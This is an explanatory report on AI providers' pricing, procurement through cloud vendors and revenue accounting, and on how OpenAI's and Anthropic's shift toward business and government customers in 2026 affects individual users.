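# How AI companies' shift from consumer products to business and government contracts affects individual users

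## What AI providers sell, who pays, and the economic terms involved

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and earn money by selling access to them. Most people first used these models through a consumer product. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, was free to anyone who opened an account, and a paid plan followed a few months later. Since then, AI providers have shifted towards businesses and governments, which buy far more and pay on different terms. This shift matters to individual users, meaning people who use AI on their own account, free or paid. The term excludes employees working on an employer's account, though many people use both kinds of account in a day.

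Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the company's share prospectus that about $13.1 billion of this, roughly 80%, came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. Individuals therefore accounted for at most about a fifth of the total.

### Ways of paying for a model

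Many people pay nothing. A free account gives limited use, often of a weaker model, and the provider bears the cost in the hope that some users will upgrade. The provider can also earn from free users in other ways. OpenAI's *Pricing* page says that free users' conversations are used for training unless they opt out, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* announced a test of ads on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI said it was testing ads because they help keep free and low-priced access available.

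A flat-price subscription charges a fixed monthly fee for use up to a limit the provider sets. In September 2026, ChatGPT's individual plans cost $8, $20, and $100 or $200 a month, according to Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026). Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* page lists similar prices of $20, $100 and $200. Subscribers never get a surprising bill, but they have to stop when they reach a limit. Anthropic limits use per week and, on every plan except the most expensive, per five hours.

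Businesses can buy much the same product by the seat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* lists an ordinary seat at $25 per user per month, or $20 on an annual contract, with a minimum of two seats. This is about what an individual pays for the $20 plan, but it also includes central billing, administrative controls and OpenAI's commitment not to train on the firm's data. A Premium seat costs $100 to $125 and allows five times as much use.

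Software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Providers meter all API use in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and quote prices per million tokens. OpenAI's price list for large corporate agreements has separate rates for input tokens, cached input tokens (text the model has recently processed and can reuse cheaply) and output tokens, and the charge is the sum of the three. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive general model on that list, costs $10 per million tokens of input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Sending it 20,000 tokens of documents and getting a 2,000-token answer costs 30 cents, of which 20 cents is for input. If 15,000 of the input tokens were already in the cache, the total falls to 16.5 cents. The same request without caching costs a third of a cent on the small GPT-6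 Luna. Anthropic's price range is nearly as wide, from $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on Haiku 5.5 to $8 and $40 on Fable 5.2, according to the December 2026 count in IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025).

Usage-based pricing has no built-in spending limit. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relayed an anonymously sourced report from the news site Axios that a consultant's client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after setting no limits on its employees' use. Whether or not the figure is exact, a subscriber paying $20 a month could not run up a bill that large.

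Providers also sell through cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Governments buy seats and tokens as businesses do, but add their own requirements. OpenAI charges 1.1 times its standard rate in the environment it runs for FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

### Vendor of record

An individual can buy software with a card, but a large organisation usually needs a signed contract, a security review, an agreement on data handling and an entry in the billing system, which take staff time before anyone uses the product. Once a supplier has completed this process, it becomes the buyer's vendor of record, and further purchases from it need no new procurement.

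"Vendor of record" is a public purchasing term. In the Canadian province of Ontario, Supply Ontario's *Become a vendor* explains, a vendor gets this status by meeting the requirements of an open competition and signing a master agreement with the government. Public bodies can then buy from it for a set period on set terms and prices, according to Supply Ontario's *Enterprise-wide Vendor of Record (VOR) Arrangements and Volume Licensing Agreements (VLAs)*, sometimes after a further selection round among the listed vendors. Buying outside these arrangements is slower, since even the lighter procedure open to a ministry for services worth less than C$121,200 requires inviting at least three vendors to write proposals. Being on the list is therefore a significant advantage. Humber Polytechnic's *Vendor of Record (VOR) Lists Available on the Finance Website* asks staff at the public college to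 check the lists before starting any new procurement.

Private companies use the idea more loosely, since no law obliges them to hold a competition, but they get the same convenience. Suppose an insurer has run its systems for years on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and has promised to spend $10 million there this year. Its programmers want Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The insurer could negotiate with OpenAI or, since April 2026, get Codex through Amazon, at first in a limited preview. OpenAI (2026) presents this as a way to keep the security controls, billing and procurement a company already has with AWS. Eligible customers can count their Codex use towards the spending they have promised Amazon. If the insurer would otherwise spend only $9 million, and owes the full $10 million either way, its first $1 million of Codex use costs it nothing extra.

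Price per token plays little part in the decision to buy AI models through a cloud provider. Amazon matched OpenAI's own rates when the GPT-5.6 models reached AWS in July (Amazon, 2026). Microsoft's cloud customers could buy OpenAI's models this way earlier. Until the week of the Amazon deal, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had required developers to use Microsoft's cloud for most OpenAI services, as Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported. Anthropic also sells its developer platform through AWS, without separate credentials, contracts or billing relationships. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says customers receive one Amazon invoice, which counts in full against their existing commitments.

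### What an answer costs the provider

Ordinary software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, so the maker of a word processor can give copies to students and lose very little. An AI model is also expensive to develop, and it is trained only once however many people use it, but every answer it produces takes additional compute, the computing capacity on which models run. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) treats tokens as a factor of production because producing them takes up processors and memory and consumes electricity.

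In practice the one-time cost recurs, because a provider that has finished one model starts on the next. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, Kahn reports. Serving took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, far less than outsiders had guessed. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, published before the prospectus, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes put the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service) at about 44%, against roughly 70% for Microsoft. Total spending on compute and infrastructure, including research, also fell quickly relative to revenue, from $2.51 per dollar in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to prospectus figures cited by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: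 Reset to Zero*.

The average customer is profitable to serve, but profit varies by user. Unlike with a word processor, the provider's costs rise with the number of tokens processed. Someone on a free plan brings in little or no revenue, and a subscriber who uses the service all day pays the same fee as one who asks a question a week.

Compute is scarce as well as costly. Providers reserve it years ahead, and Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, much of which it must pay regardless of demand. Its customers have made no matching commitment, and many can cut their use or leave at short notice. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, according to figures cited by He et al. They attribute much of the growth to agents, programs that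 work through a task in many steps and use tokens at each one. When requests exceed capacity, the provider decides which customers wait. Anthropic's $100 plan includes priority at busy times, but its $20 plan does not.

### Switching, prices and surplus

A switching cost is the money, time or quality a buyer loses by moving to another supplier. Opening a new bank account may be free, for example, but the customer still has to move their salary and every regular payment. Lock-in occurs when a buyer's switching cost is high enough for the current supplier to charge more than rivals would. A printer that accepts only its maker's cartridges locks in its owner, so the maker can sell the printer cheaply and expect to make up the money on cartridges.

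Companies worry about lock-in when they buy AI. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises them to resist long-term contracts. Amazon's cloud service offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others under the same controls, so the insurer in the example can change models quite easily but would find it hard to leave Amazon.

Commoditisation occurs when rival products become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price, as drivers do with petrol. If AI models become similar enough, providers will struggle to charge much above cost, and individuals will benefit along with everyone else.

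Price discrimination means charging different buyers different prices for the same thing. A cinema, for example, sells cheaper tickets to students who would otherwise stay at home, while still charging other people full price. AI providers do it through negotiation. OpenAI lists the same price on its *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers as on its corporate price list, $10 per million input tokens, but large customers can negotiate discounts. Anthropic charges businesses less per token if they sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend they cannot cancel, which does reduce the provider's risk. Individuals get no comparable volume discount. On Anthropic's plans, paying five times as much buys five times the use, and paying ten times as much buys ten times the weekly use, although the more expensive plans add features and some API credit.

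Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. A fan who would have paid $50 for a concert ticket but paid $30 has a surplus of $20. A free chatbot can create a large surplus while earning its provider nothing, so a provider's revenue is a poor measure of how much individuals benefit from its products.

### Run-rate and recognised revenue

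News reports about AI companies often give run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic reported a run-rate above $65 billion in July 2026, though customers had not paid it that much. Rolfes divides that figure by twelve to get about $5.4 billion a month, which is closer to what the company was earning.

Recognised revenue is what a company has earned in a period under accounting rules. For a fast-growing company, it is far below run-rate. Anthropic's run-rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, but its recognised revenue for the year was $4.6 billion. Companies also define run-rate differently, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that some annualise bookings (orders) instead of revenue.

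Sales through cloud companies also make providers' revenues harder to compare. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use a model and Amazon keeps $20, the provider may report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or $80 of revenue. Before the prospectus came out, Futurum warned that Anthropic's practice of reporting the full amount made its headline figures look larger beside those of companies that report only what they keep.

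### Two expectations for individual users

Business contracts may take compute and attention away from individuals. A business pays for every extra token while a subscriber pays a flat fee, so a provider short of capacity earns more by serving the business. Its engineers will also tend to work on what large customers ask for. If this is right, individuals should see tighter limits, later access to the best models, or higher prices as contracts grow. Forrester, writing for corporate buyers, expected their prices to rise too, because providers were still subsidising part of the use and investors would not tolerate that for long.

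The opposite expectation is that business contracts pay for things individuals could not. At $20 a month, it would take about 81 million subscribers to cover what Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026, not counting the cost of answering their questions. Businesses can cover that cost, and the resulting model can then serve everyone. If this is right, individuals should get better models for the same fee, and free access should survive.

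How business contracts affect individual users depends much on the span of time. In any given month, computing capacity is fixed, so capacity used to serve a bank can't serve a student. Over several years, the bank's money pays for more data centres. The student may wait now and benefit later, or businesses may buy the new capacity too.

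## OpenAI moves resources from consumer products to business customers

Inflection AI turned from consumers to businesses two years before OpenAI did. In May 2023 the start-up released Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a patient, friendly companion. By March 2024 Pi had about a million daily users but earned almost nothing. That month Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly for the right to use its models. The remaining staff began selling AI to businesses. They kept Pi running, but in August 2024 they announced a cap on free use and a way for users to export their conversations.

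OpenAI shifted toward business customers from a much stronger position, as ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot among consumers. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told shareholders on 14 August that consumers had brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and businesses the other 40%, but that business revenue had since moved ahead, The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reported.

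### The end of the "side quests"

In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly declared a "code red" after Google's latest Gemini model topped the rankings, and prioritized improving ChatGPT over other projects. At that point OpenAI was still responding to competitors by improving its consumer product.

By mid-March 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told employees that the company had to concentrate on coding and business users and not be "distracted by side quests". Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* lists these side projects, including a feed of AI-made videos, a web browser, shopping tools, a health service, devices designed by Jony Ive (formerly of Apple) and an "adult mode" for sexual conversations. Simo also called Anthropic's growth a "wake-up call", according to *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026).

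The best-known project OpenAI cut was Sora, which generated short videos from written descriptions. OpenAI previewed it in February 2024 and in September 2025 released an app that let people put themselves into videos and share them. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and it also decided not to offer video in ChatGPT. It set 26 April as the last day for the app and website and 24 September for the API, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but that deal also ended before any money was paid.

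On the same day, OpenAI stopped handling purchases inside ChatGPT. Its Instant Checkout feature, launched in September 2025, had let people buy from Walmart, Etsy sellers and Shopify merchants without leaving the conversation. Rumage reports that handling retailers' transactions was harder than OpenAI had expected. ChatGPT still finds and compares products, but shoppers now pay through the retailer's system. OpenAI also paused adult mode indefinitely.

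OpenAI gave up its browser, Atlas, more gradually. It had released Atlas in October 2025 with a ChatGPT sidebar that could answer questions about the page on screen and carry out tasks. In March OpenAI announced that it would combine Atlas, ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in a single desktop application. Denise Dresser, then the chief revenue officer, described this "superapp" in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026) as the place where employees would get things done. By late August OpenAI was winding Atlas down.

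OpenAI had also merged the ChatGPT and Codex product teams, and the teams that managed their computing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), which relays reporting by TIME magazine. The computing merger may matter more to individual users than any closure, because separate teams can each defend a share of the processors. After the merger, the same people presumably decide how much capacity goes to individual users' chats and how much to companies' coding agents.

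In April, Dresser said businesses made up more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue and expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. They did so in July. Business revenue grew 32% that month and total revenue grew 20%, Friar told shareholders. According to Quartz (2026), Friar credited the GPT-5.6 models, Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for businesses, at a staff meeting.

### Why OpenAI changed course

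OpenAI's executives mainly cited Anthropic as the reason for the shift, because its coding agent, Claude Code, had won over programmers and then their employers. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Tech Brew that business customers bring larger and more predictable revenue, and that buyers can more easily see the return on coding tools. Altman admitted to TIME that OpenAI had made "some missteps" in its products and had fallen behind in research.

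Axios' *The AI spending flip* reported that by mid-March Anthropic was receiving more than 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time. OpenAI and Anthropic had split this spending evenly ten weeks earlier, and OpenAI had led by 60 to 40 in early December. The figures come from Ramp, a payments firm that provides company cards and pays bills for American businesses.

Ramp's sample covers only its own customers, who tend to be younger and more technology-minded than American firms in general, and it omits governments and foreign companies. It also excludes purchases that firms make outside Ramp, which probably include many of the AI models that large companies buy through their cloud contracts. OpenAI has long sold through Microsoft, so this gap could make its share look smaller than it is. The 73% figure covers only first-time buyers, so it would exclude a firm that bought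 ChatGPT seats in 2024 and doubled them in 2026.

These gaps make OpenAI's exact share unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain its fall from 60% to about a quarter, because Ramp's customers were much the same kind of firm in December as in March. OpenAI probably lost many new buyers that winter, though its business revenue still grew because existing customers were spending more. Even so, Anthropic had passed it in total revenue by the second quarter, with $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. The two companies count revenue differently, which exaggerates the gap.

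The cost of free users is a weaker explanation. Axios reports that OpenAI loses money on consumers because it subsidises the tokens they use. OpenAI (2026) says its products reached more than a billion people a week in August, and 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that the company announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. Roughly nine in ten users therefore pay nothing. But that had been true for years, and in 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to free users rather than withdrawing free access.

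Free users also help OpenAI sell to companies. Dresser wrote that ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users (as of April) meant that employees already knew how to work with it, which makes it easier for a firm to introduce. Mitch Ashley of the research company Futurum told Tech Brew that ChatGPT's consumer features would increasingly serve to bring in business customers. If so, part of what OpenAI spends on free answers is marketing, and moving towards business gives it a reason to keep spending that money.

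Scarce compute is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Before announcing Sora's closure, OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's processors to a new model, code-named Spud, that powers coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed training another video model to work inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI rejected the proposal because of the cost.

Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the second quarter was $10.1 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), or about $110 million a day, so Sora accounted for only about 1% of it. Closing Sora helped OpenAI more by freeing processors than by saving money, because the company had a better use for the processors.

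Running a free product has an opportunity cost, which is the revenue the same processors could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a set of processors costs OpenAI $1,000 a day however it uses them. If they make free videos, OpenAI loses $1,000. If they run coding agents for companies that pay by the token, they might bring in $1,500, a gain of $500. The video app therefore costs OpenAI $1,500 a day in lost revenue, though its accounts show a loss of only $1,000. A company would ordinarily buy more processors and do both, but it has to choose when it can't get them soon enough.

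The same reasoning applies to subscribers, who pay a flat fee however much they use the product. A provider gains from serving them well only because some would otherwise cancel. If it is short of compute, it therefore has a reason to limit their heaviest uses first, even if subscribers as a group are profitable.

A shortage of compute does not explain every product that OpenAI dropped. A checkout button needs very little compute, so the end of Instant Checkout fits better with another of Simo's complaints, that fragmentation was slowing the company down and making it harder to reach the quality it wanted. Engineers and managers are scarce too. OpenAI also did not drop every costly consumer project, as eWeek notes that it is still pursuing consumer devices and humanoid robots.

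OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Sacra, it filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June 2026, less than three months after announcing Sora's closure. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* presented the closure partly as preparation for the listing, because it removed a category of copyright and safety risk. Users had made unauthorised videos of public figures, and celebrities' estates had complained. Adult mode would have carried similar risks.

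A stock market listing would be reason enough for OpenAI to simplify its business, but it probably would have moved towards business customers without one. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. It kept courting business customers through the autumn despite the delay. OpenAI spends far more than it earns and needs new money from private investors whether or not it lists, and they want to see growth as much as buyers of listed shares do.

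### How much OpenAI earns, and from whom

OpenAI is still a private company, so most of its figures reach the public through people who have seen what it tells investors. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). In November, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue had been about $50 billion at the end of September.

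| Period or date in 2026 | Amount | Kind of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $5.7 billion | Revenue for the quarter | Wheatley |
| April to June | $6.7 billion | Revenue for the quarter | Wheatley |
| Mid-August | $40 billion | Run-rate | The Next Web |
| Late September | Nearly $70 billion | Run-rate, adding partners' share of sales | Mills |
| End of September | About $50 billion | Run-rate, counting only OpenAI's share of certain partner sales | Dina |
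| July to September | $10 billion | Revenue for the quarter | Dina |
| End of November | About $50 billion | Run-rate | Forlini |

The two September figures cover the same sales. The higher one includes the cut that partners such as Microsoft keep on certain sales, which Anthropic counts as revenue and OpenAI normally does not. Mills found that OpenAI gave investors the higher figure so they could compare the two companies using Anthropic's method.

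In October, news reports gave a different $70 billion figure, which was OpenAI's forecast for its run-rate at the end of the year. 虎嗅网 treats this as growth of 40% from the $50 billion starting point. OpenAI now looks unlikely to reach it, because its run-rate at the end of November was still about $50 billion, about 20% below what the company had expected internally.

The accounting method also changes consumers' apparent share of revenue. At the end of September, consumers and businesses each brought in about half of OpenAI's revenue, or roughly $25 billion a year on its usual method. Partners sell mainly to businesses. If all of the extra $20 billion came from businesses, they would account for $45 billion of the $70 billion total, and consumers for a little over a third.

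Run-rate is also well above OpenAI's actual revenue. Four quarters like the third would bring in $40 billion, but the run-rate was $50 billion because sales rose during the quarter and the calculation uses sales at its end. OpenAI adds up what it receives from active subscriptions and projects a year of metered use from recent data, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), although the company declined to explain its method to Fortune. Subscription revenue is fairly steady from month to month, but metered use can fall as soon as a large customer finds a cheaper model, so the projection becomes less certain as sales to businesses grow.

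OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion in the third quarter but fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reported that the adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion in stock pay. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million.

Because of these losses, individual users depend on investors as well as business customers. Revenue from businesses and individuals together covers less than half of OpenAI's spending, and investors supply most of the rest. Investors have become harder to persuade, and OpenAI is struggling to reach the target for its latest funding round even after cutting it from $30 billion to $20 billion. If the money runs short, OpenAI will have to bring in more money from its customers or spend less on them, and the obvious way to save is to spend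 less on free users.

### What individual users lost and gained

People who used Sora lost it completely. Free users with an invitation had been able to make about five ten-second videos a day. Subscribers on the $20 plan could make longer ones, and those on the $200 plan got a better model and clips of up to 25 seconds. App users had at most 33 days between the announcement and the app's last day, while developers using the API had six months. Anyone can open an API account, but those who build on an API are mostly businesses with products to keep running.

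OpenAI made a similar distinction when it retired GPT-4o, which it had released in May 2024. Many users had grown attached to the model's warm manner. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they complained so loudly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave subscribers 15 days' notice. Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans had 64 days, until 3 April, to keep using it inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Developers could still use the model through the API for the time being.

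OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI decided to retire the model more than six weeks before Simo's speech, and keeping old models running uses capacity whoever the customers are, so the shift to business probably didn't cause the retirement. The different notice periods for businesses and individuals are better evidence of how OpenAI treats its customers. There is a reasonable case for giving businesses longer, because a firm that has built a model into its procedures needs time to test a replacement. But someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year also had to find a replacement, and had a quarter of the time to do so.

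Individuals benefited mostly through tools for work. OpenAI first offered Codex in May 2025 to business customers and $200 subscribers, and opened it to $20 subscribers a few weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for large firms, but a student writing a first program can use the same agent. One team now builds both ChatGPT and Codex, so features that OpenAI develops for companies should reach subscribers more easily. The planned desktop application would add Atlas's browsing to the same product.

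Business customers' bargaining has also helped some individuals. Friar told shareholders that these customers had stopped trying to use as many tokens as possible and begun to look at what they got for the money. OpenAI responded by cutting prices across its models, and Friar said the newest model was 54% more efficient at coding tasks. A freelance developer who pays by the token gets these price cuts without negotiating. A subscriber pays a flat fee and benefits only if OpenAI uses the savings to raise usage limits or improve its models.

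People who use ChatGPT to write software or prepare reports therefore have a better product than a year ago for the same monthly fee. But those who paid for it to make videos, or to talk to a particular model, have lost what they were paying for.

OpenAI's consumer revenue kept growing, so the company did not abandon consumers. If consumers brought in 60% of revenue in the first quarter, consumer revenue rose by nearly half in six months, from about $3.4 billion to $5 billion, which was half of the third quarter's total. Business revenue more than doubled over the same period, from about $2.3 billion to $5 billion. The July figures are consistent with this. If business revenue had only just reached half of the total at the end of a month in which it grew 32% and the total grew 20%, consumer revenue grew by about 10% that month. Mills reported that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the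 third quarter than in the whole of 2025.

Since September, spending by both individuals and businesses has grown less than OpenAI expected, according to 虎嗅网. This gives OpenAI little reason to neglect the 100 million people who pay it every month. Users who pay nothing have less leverage, since OpenAI earns money from them only when it shows them ads, they upgrade, or they help bring in an employer as a customer.

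## Anthropic's prospectus and what it says about individual users

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has had to publish its financial figures because it wanted to sell shares to the public. The main document is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Most of it is a prospectus, which describes a company's business, accounts and risks to potential investors. Investors can sue over serious errors in a prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than leaked ones.

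Anthropic's audited accounts end with 2025, and its 2026 figures are unaudited, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The 2026 figures matter most here because the business was much smaller a few years ago. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. It then rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone.

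### Usage-based and subscription revenue

The notes to Anthropic's accounts divide its revenue by how customers pay. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark examined them in an article that 华尔街见闻 republished as *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (roughly, "After reading the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users"). Sacra's *Anthropic* gives totals for the first nine months of 2026, and subtracting the first-half figures gives approximate results for the third quarter.

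| Period | Usage-based revenue | Subscription revenue | Subscriptions' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.80 billion | $0.79 billion | 17% |
| January to June 2026 | $13.06 billion | $3.22 billion | 20% |
| July to September 2026 | About $13.2 billion | About $3.7 billion | 22% |

Individual subscriptions must have made up less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Reported subscription revenue combines individuals' Claude Pro and Claude Max plans with organisations' Team and Enterprise seats, and Anthropic doesn't publish the split. If organisations paid for a third of subscription revenue, individual subscriptions brought in about 13% of total revenue.

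That ceiling applies only to subscriptions. Kahn treats usage-based revenue as money from enterprise customers, which would mean that individuals accounted for at most a fifth of all revenue. But anyone with a card can open an API account and pay by the token. A freelance programmer who does so adds to usage-based revenue, as, presumably, does a subscriber who buys extra use after reaching a plan's limit. Other people pay Anthropic without knowing it. When someone subscribes to a writing app built on Claude, the app's maker pays Anthropic, which records the money as a business's usage.

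Customer size gives a better upper limit on individuals' share of revenue. Sacra reports that 74% of revenue in the year to September came from 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and the other 26% from about 40 million smaller customers. Hardly anyone spends $100,000 a year of their own money on Claude, so all direct spending by individuals can't have been much above 26% of revenue. It was probably well below that, because the smaller customers include many firms. Only Sacra gives the figure of 40 million. It implies an average of about $230 per customer for the year, slightly less than twelve months of the $20 plan.

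### A few very large buyers

Anthropic had about 950 customers that paid over $100,000 in September 2025 and 11,900 a year later, as Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Of those 11,900, more than 1,900 paid over $1 million and about 250 paid over $10 million.

Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $8.3 billion, compared with $6.9 billion from all subscriptions worldwide, including companies' seats. Losing one of those five customers could hurt Anthropic more than losing several million subscribers.

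Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. The top five supplied 21% of revenue in the third quarter, down from an implied share of nearly 30% in the first half. No single customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in 2026, whereas two supplied 12% each in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which relays Reuters' findings from a confidential draft of the prospectus.

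Large customers can also leave at short notice, while Anthropic's compute commitments run for years. By the amended filing of 2 November, its purchase commitments and leases had reached $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At the third quarter's pace, subscriptions would bring in about $15 billion over that year. Even if individuals spent twice as much, Anthropic would need businesses to pay most of the $69.8 billion.

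### What the cloud companies earn

GeekPark reports that Anthropic made about 48% of its first-half sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Fried and Nolan both put the share at nearly half. The share rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025.

These cloud companies are already vendors of record for many large firms, and they charge Anthropic fees to sell through them. In 2025 Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google, and Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid them about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. At the same rate, fees in the first half of 2026 would have been about $1.25 billion.

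The fee of 16 cents in the dollar lets Anthropic use a procurement process that someone else has already completed. To sell directly to the insurer that has promised to spend $10 million with Amazon, Anthropic would need salespeople, lawyers and perhaps months of security review, most of which it now avoids. Anthropic said in the draft that the arrangement gives it a reach that no single institution could easily copy.

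Besides taking a fee, cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warned that this might influence how much compute they allocate to it and how hard they promote its models. Amazon and Google also sell competing models. The cloud companies handle billing too. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, so a dispute with either could delay cash even from customers who have a contract with Anthropic itself.

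Amazon and Google also supply computing power to Anthropic and own shares in it. When an insurer buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon earns a fee on the sale and can also earn money by renting out the chips that process the insurer's requests. It would gain much less from an individual who subscribed on Anthropic's website.

Anthropic keeps nearly all of the $20 that an individual subscriber pays it directly, but only about $16.80 of the $20 that an insurer pays through Amazon. Businesses are still attractive customers because their bills can grow, while the subscriber's bill stays at $20 until they change plan.

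### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic counts the whole $20 from the insurer as revenue and the $3.20 fee as a marketing expense, which accountants call gross booking. Net booking would record only the $16.80 left after the fee as revenue, and profit would be the same.

Under US accounting rules, the revenue a company records from a sale depends on its role. A "principal" controls the product until the customer gets it, which usually means that it sets the price and is responsible for delivery. It records the full amount of the sale, which is called the gross method. An "agent" arranges a sale for someone else and records only its commission. A shop that buys and resells shoes is a principal, while an estate agent who sells a $500,000 house for a 2% commission records $10,000. Anthropic says it is the principal in its cloud sales. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirmed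 that the public prospectus uses the gross method.

Reuters reports that OpenAI has told investors and employees that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting rules. Both companies may be right, because OpenAI's models reach many businesses through Microsoft, which sells them as part of its own cloud service and so may be the principal in those sales.

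The gap between the two companies' third-quarter revenue depends heavily on the accounting method. Anthropic reported $17.0 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, a gap of $7 billion. Deducting cloud fees at the 2025 rate, and assuming that the cloud share stayed at 48%, lowers Anthropic's revenue to about $15.7 billion and the gap to less than $6 billion. Using the gross method for OpenAI instead has a larger effect. It raises OpenAI's September run-rate from about $50 billion to nearly $70 billion. If third-quarter revenue rose in the same proportion, it would be almost $14 billion, and the gap would be about $3 billion.

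Anthropic's revenue is now higher than OpenAI's by either accounting method, but it was lower in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked audited accounts that put OpenAI's revenue that year at $13.07 billion, almost three times Anthropic's. A difference in accounting can't explain a reversal of that size.

The choice of method has little effect on individuals' apparent share of Anthropic's revenue. Subtracting $1.25 billion of fees from first-half revenue raises subscriptions from 19.8% of the total to 21.4%.

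### How the accounts treat individuals

Anthropic counts the cost of computing for free users as a sales and marketing expense, which treats free access as a way to find buyers. Sales and marketing expenses came to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, including the cloud companies' fees, advertising and pay for sales staff. If the fees were about $1.25 billion, everything else came to about $2.5 billion, so free access must have cost less than that.

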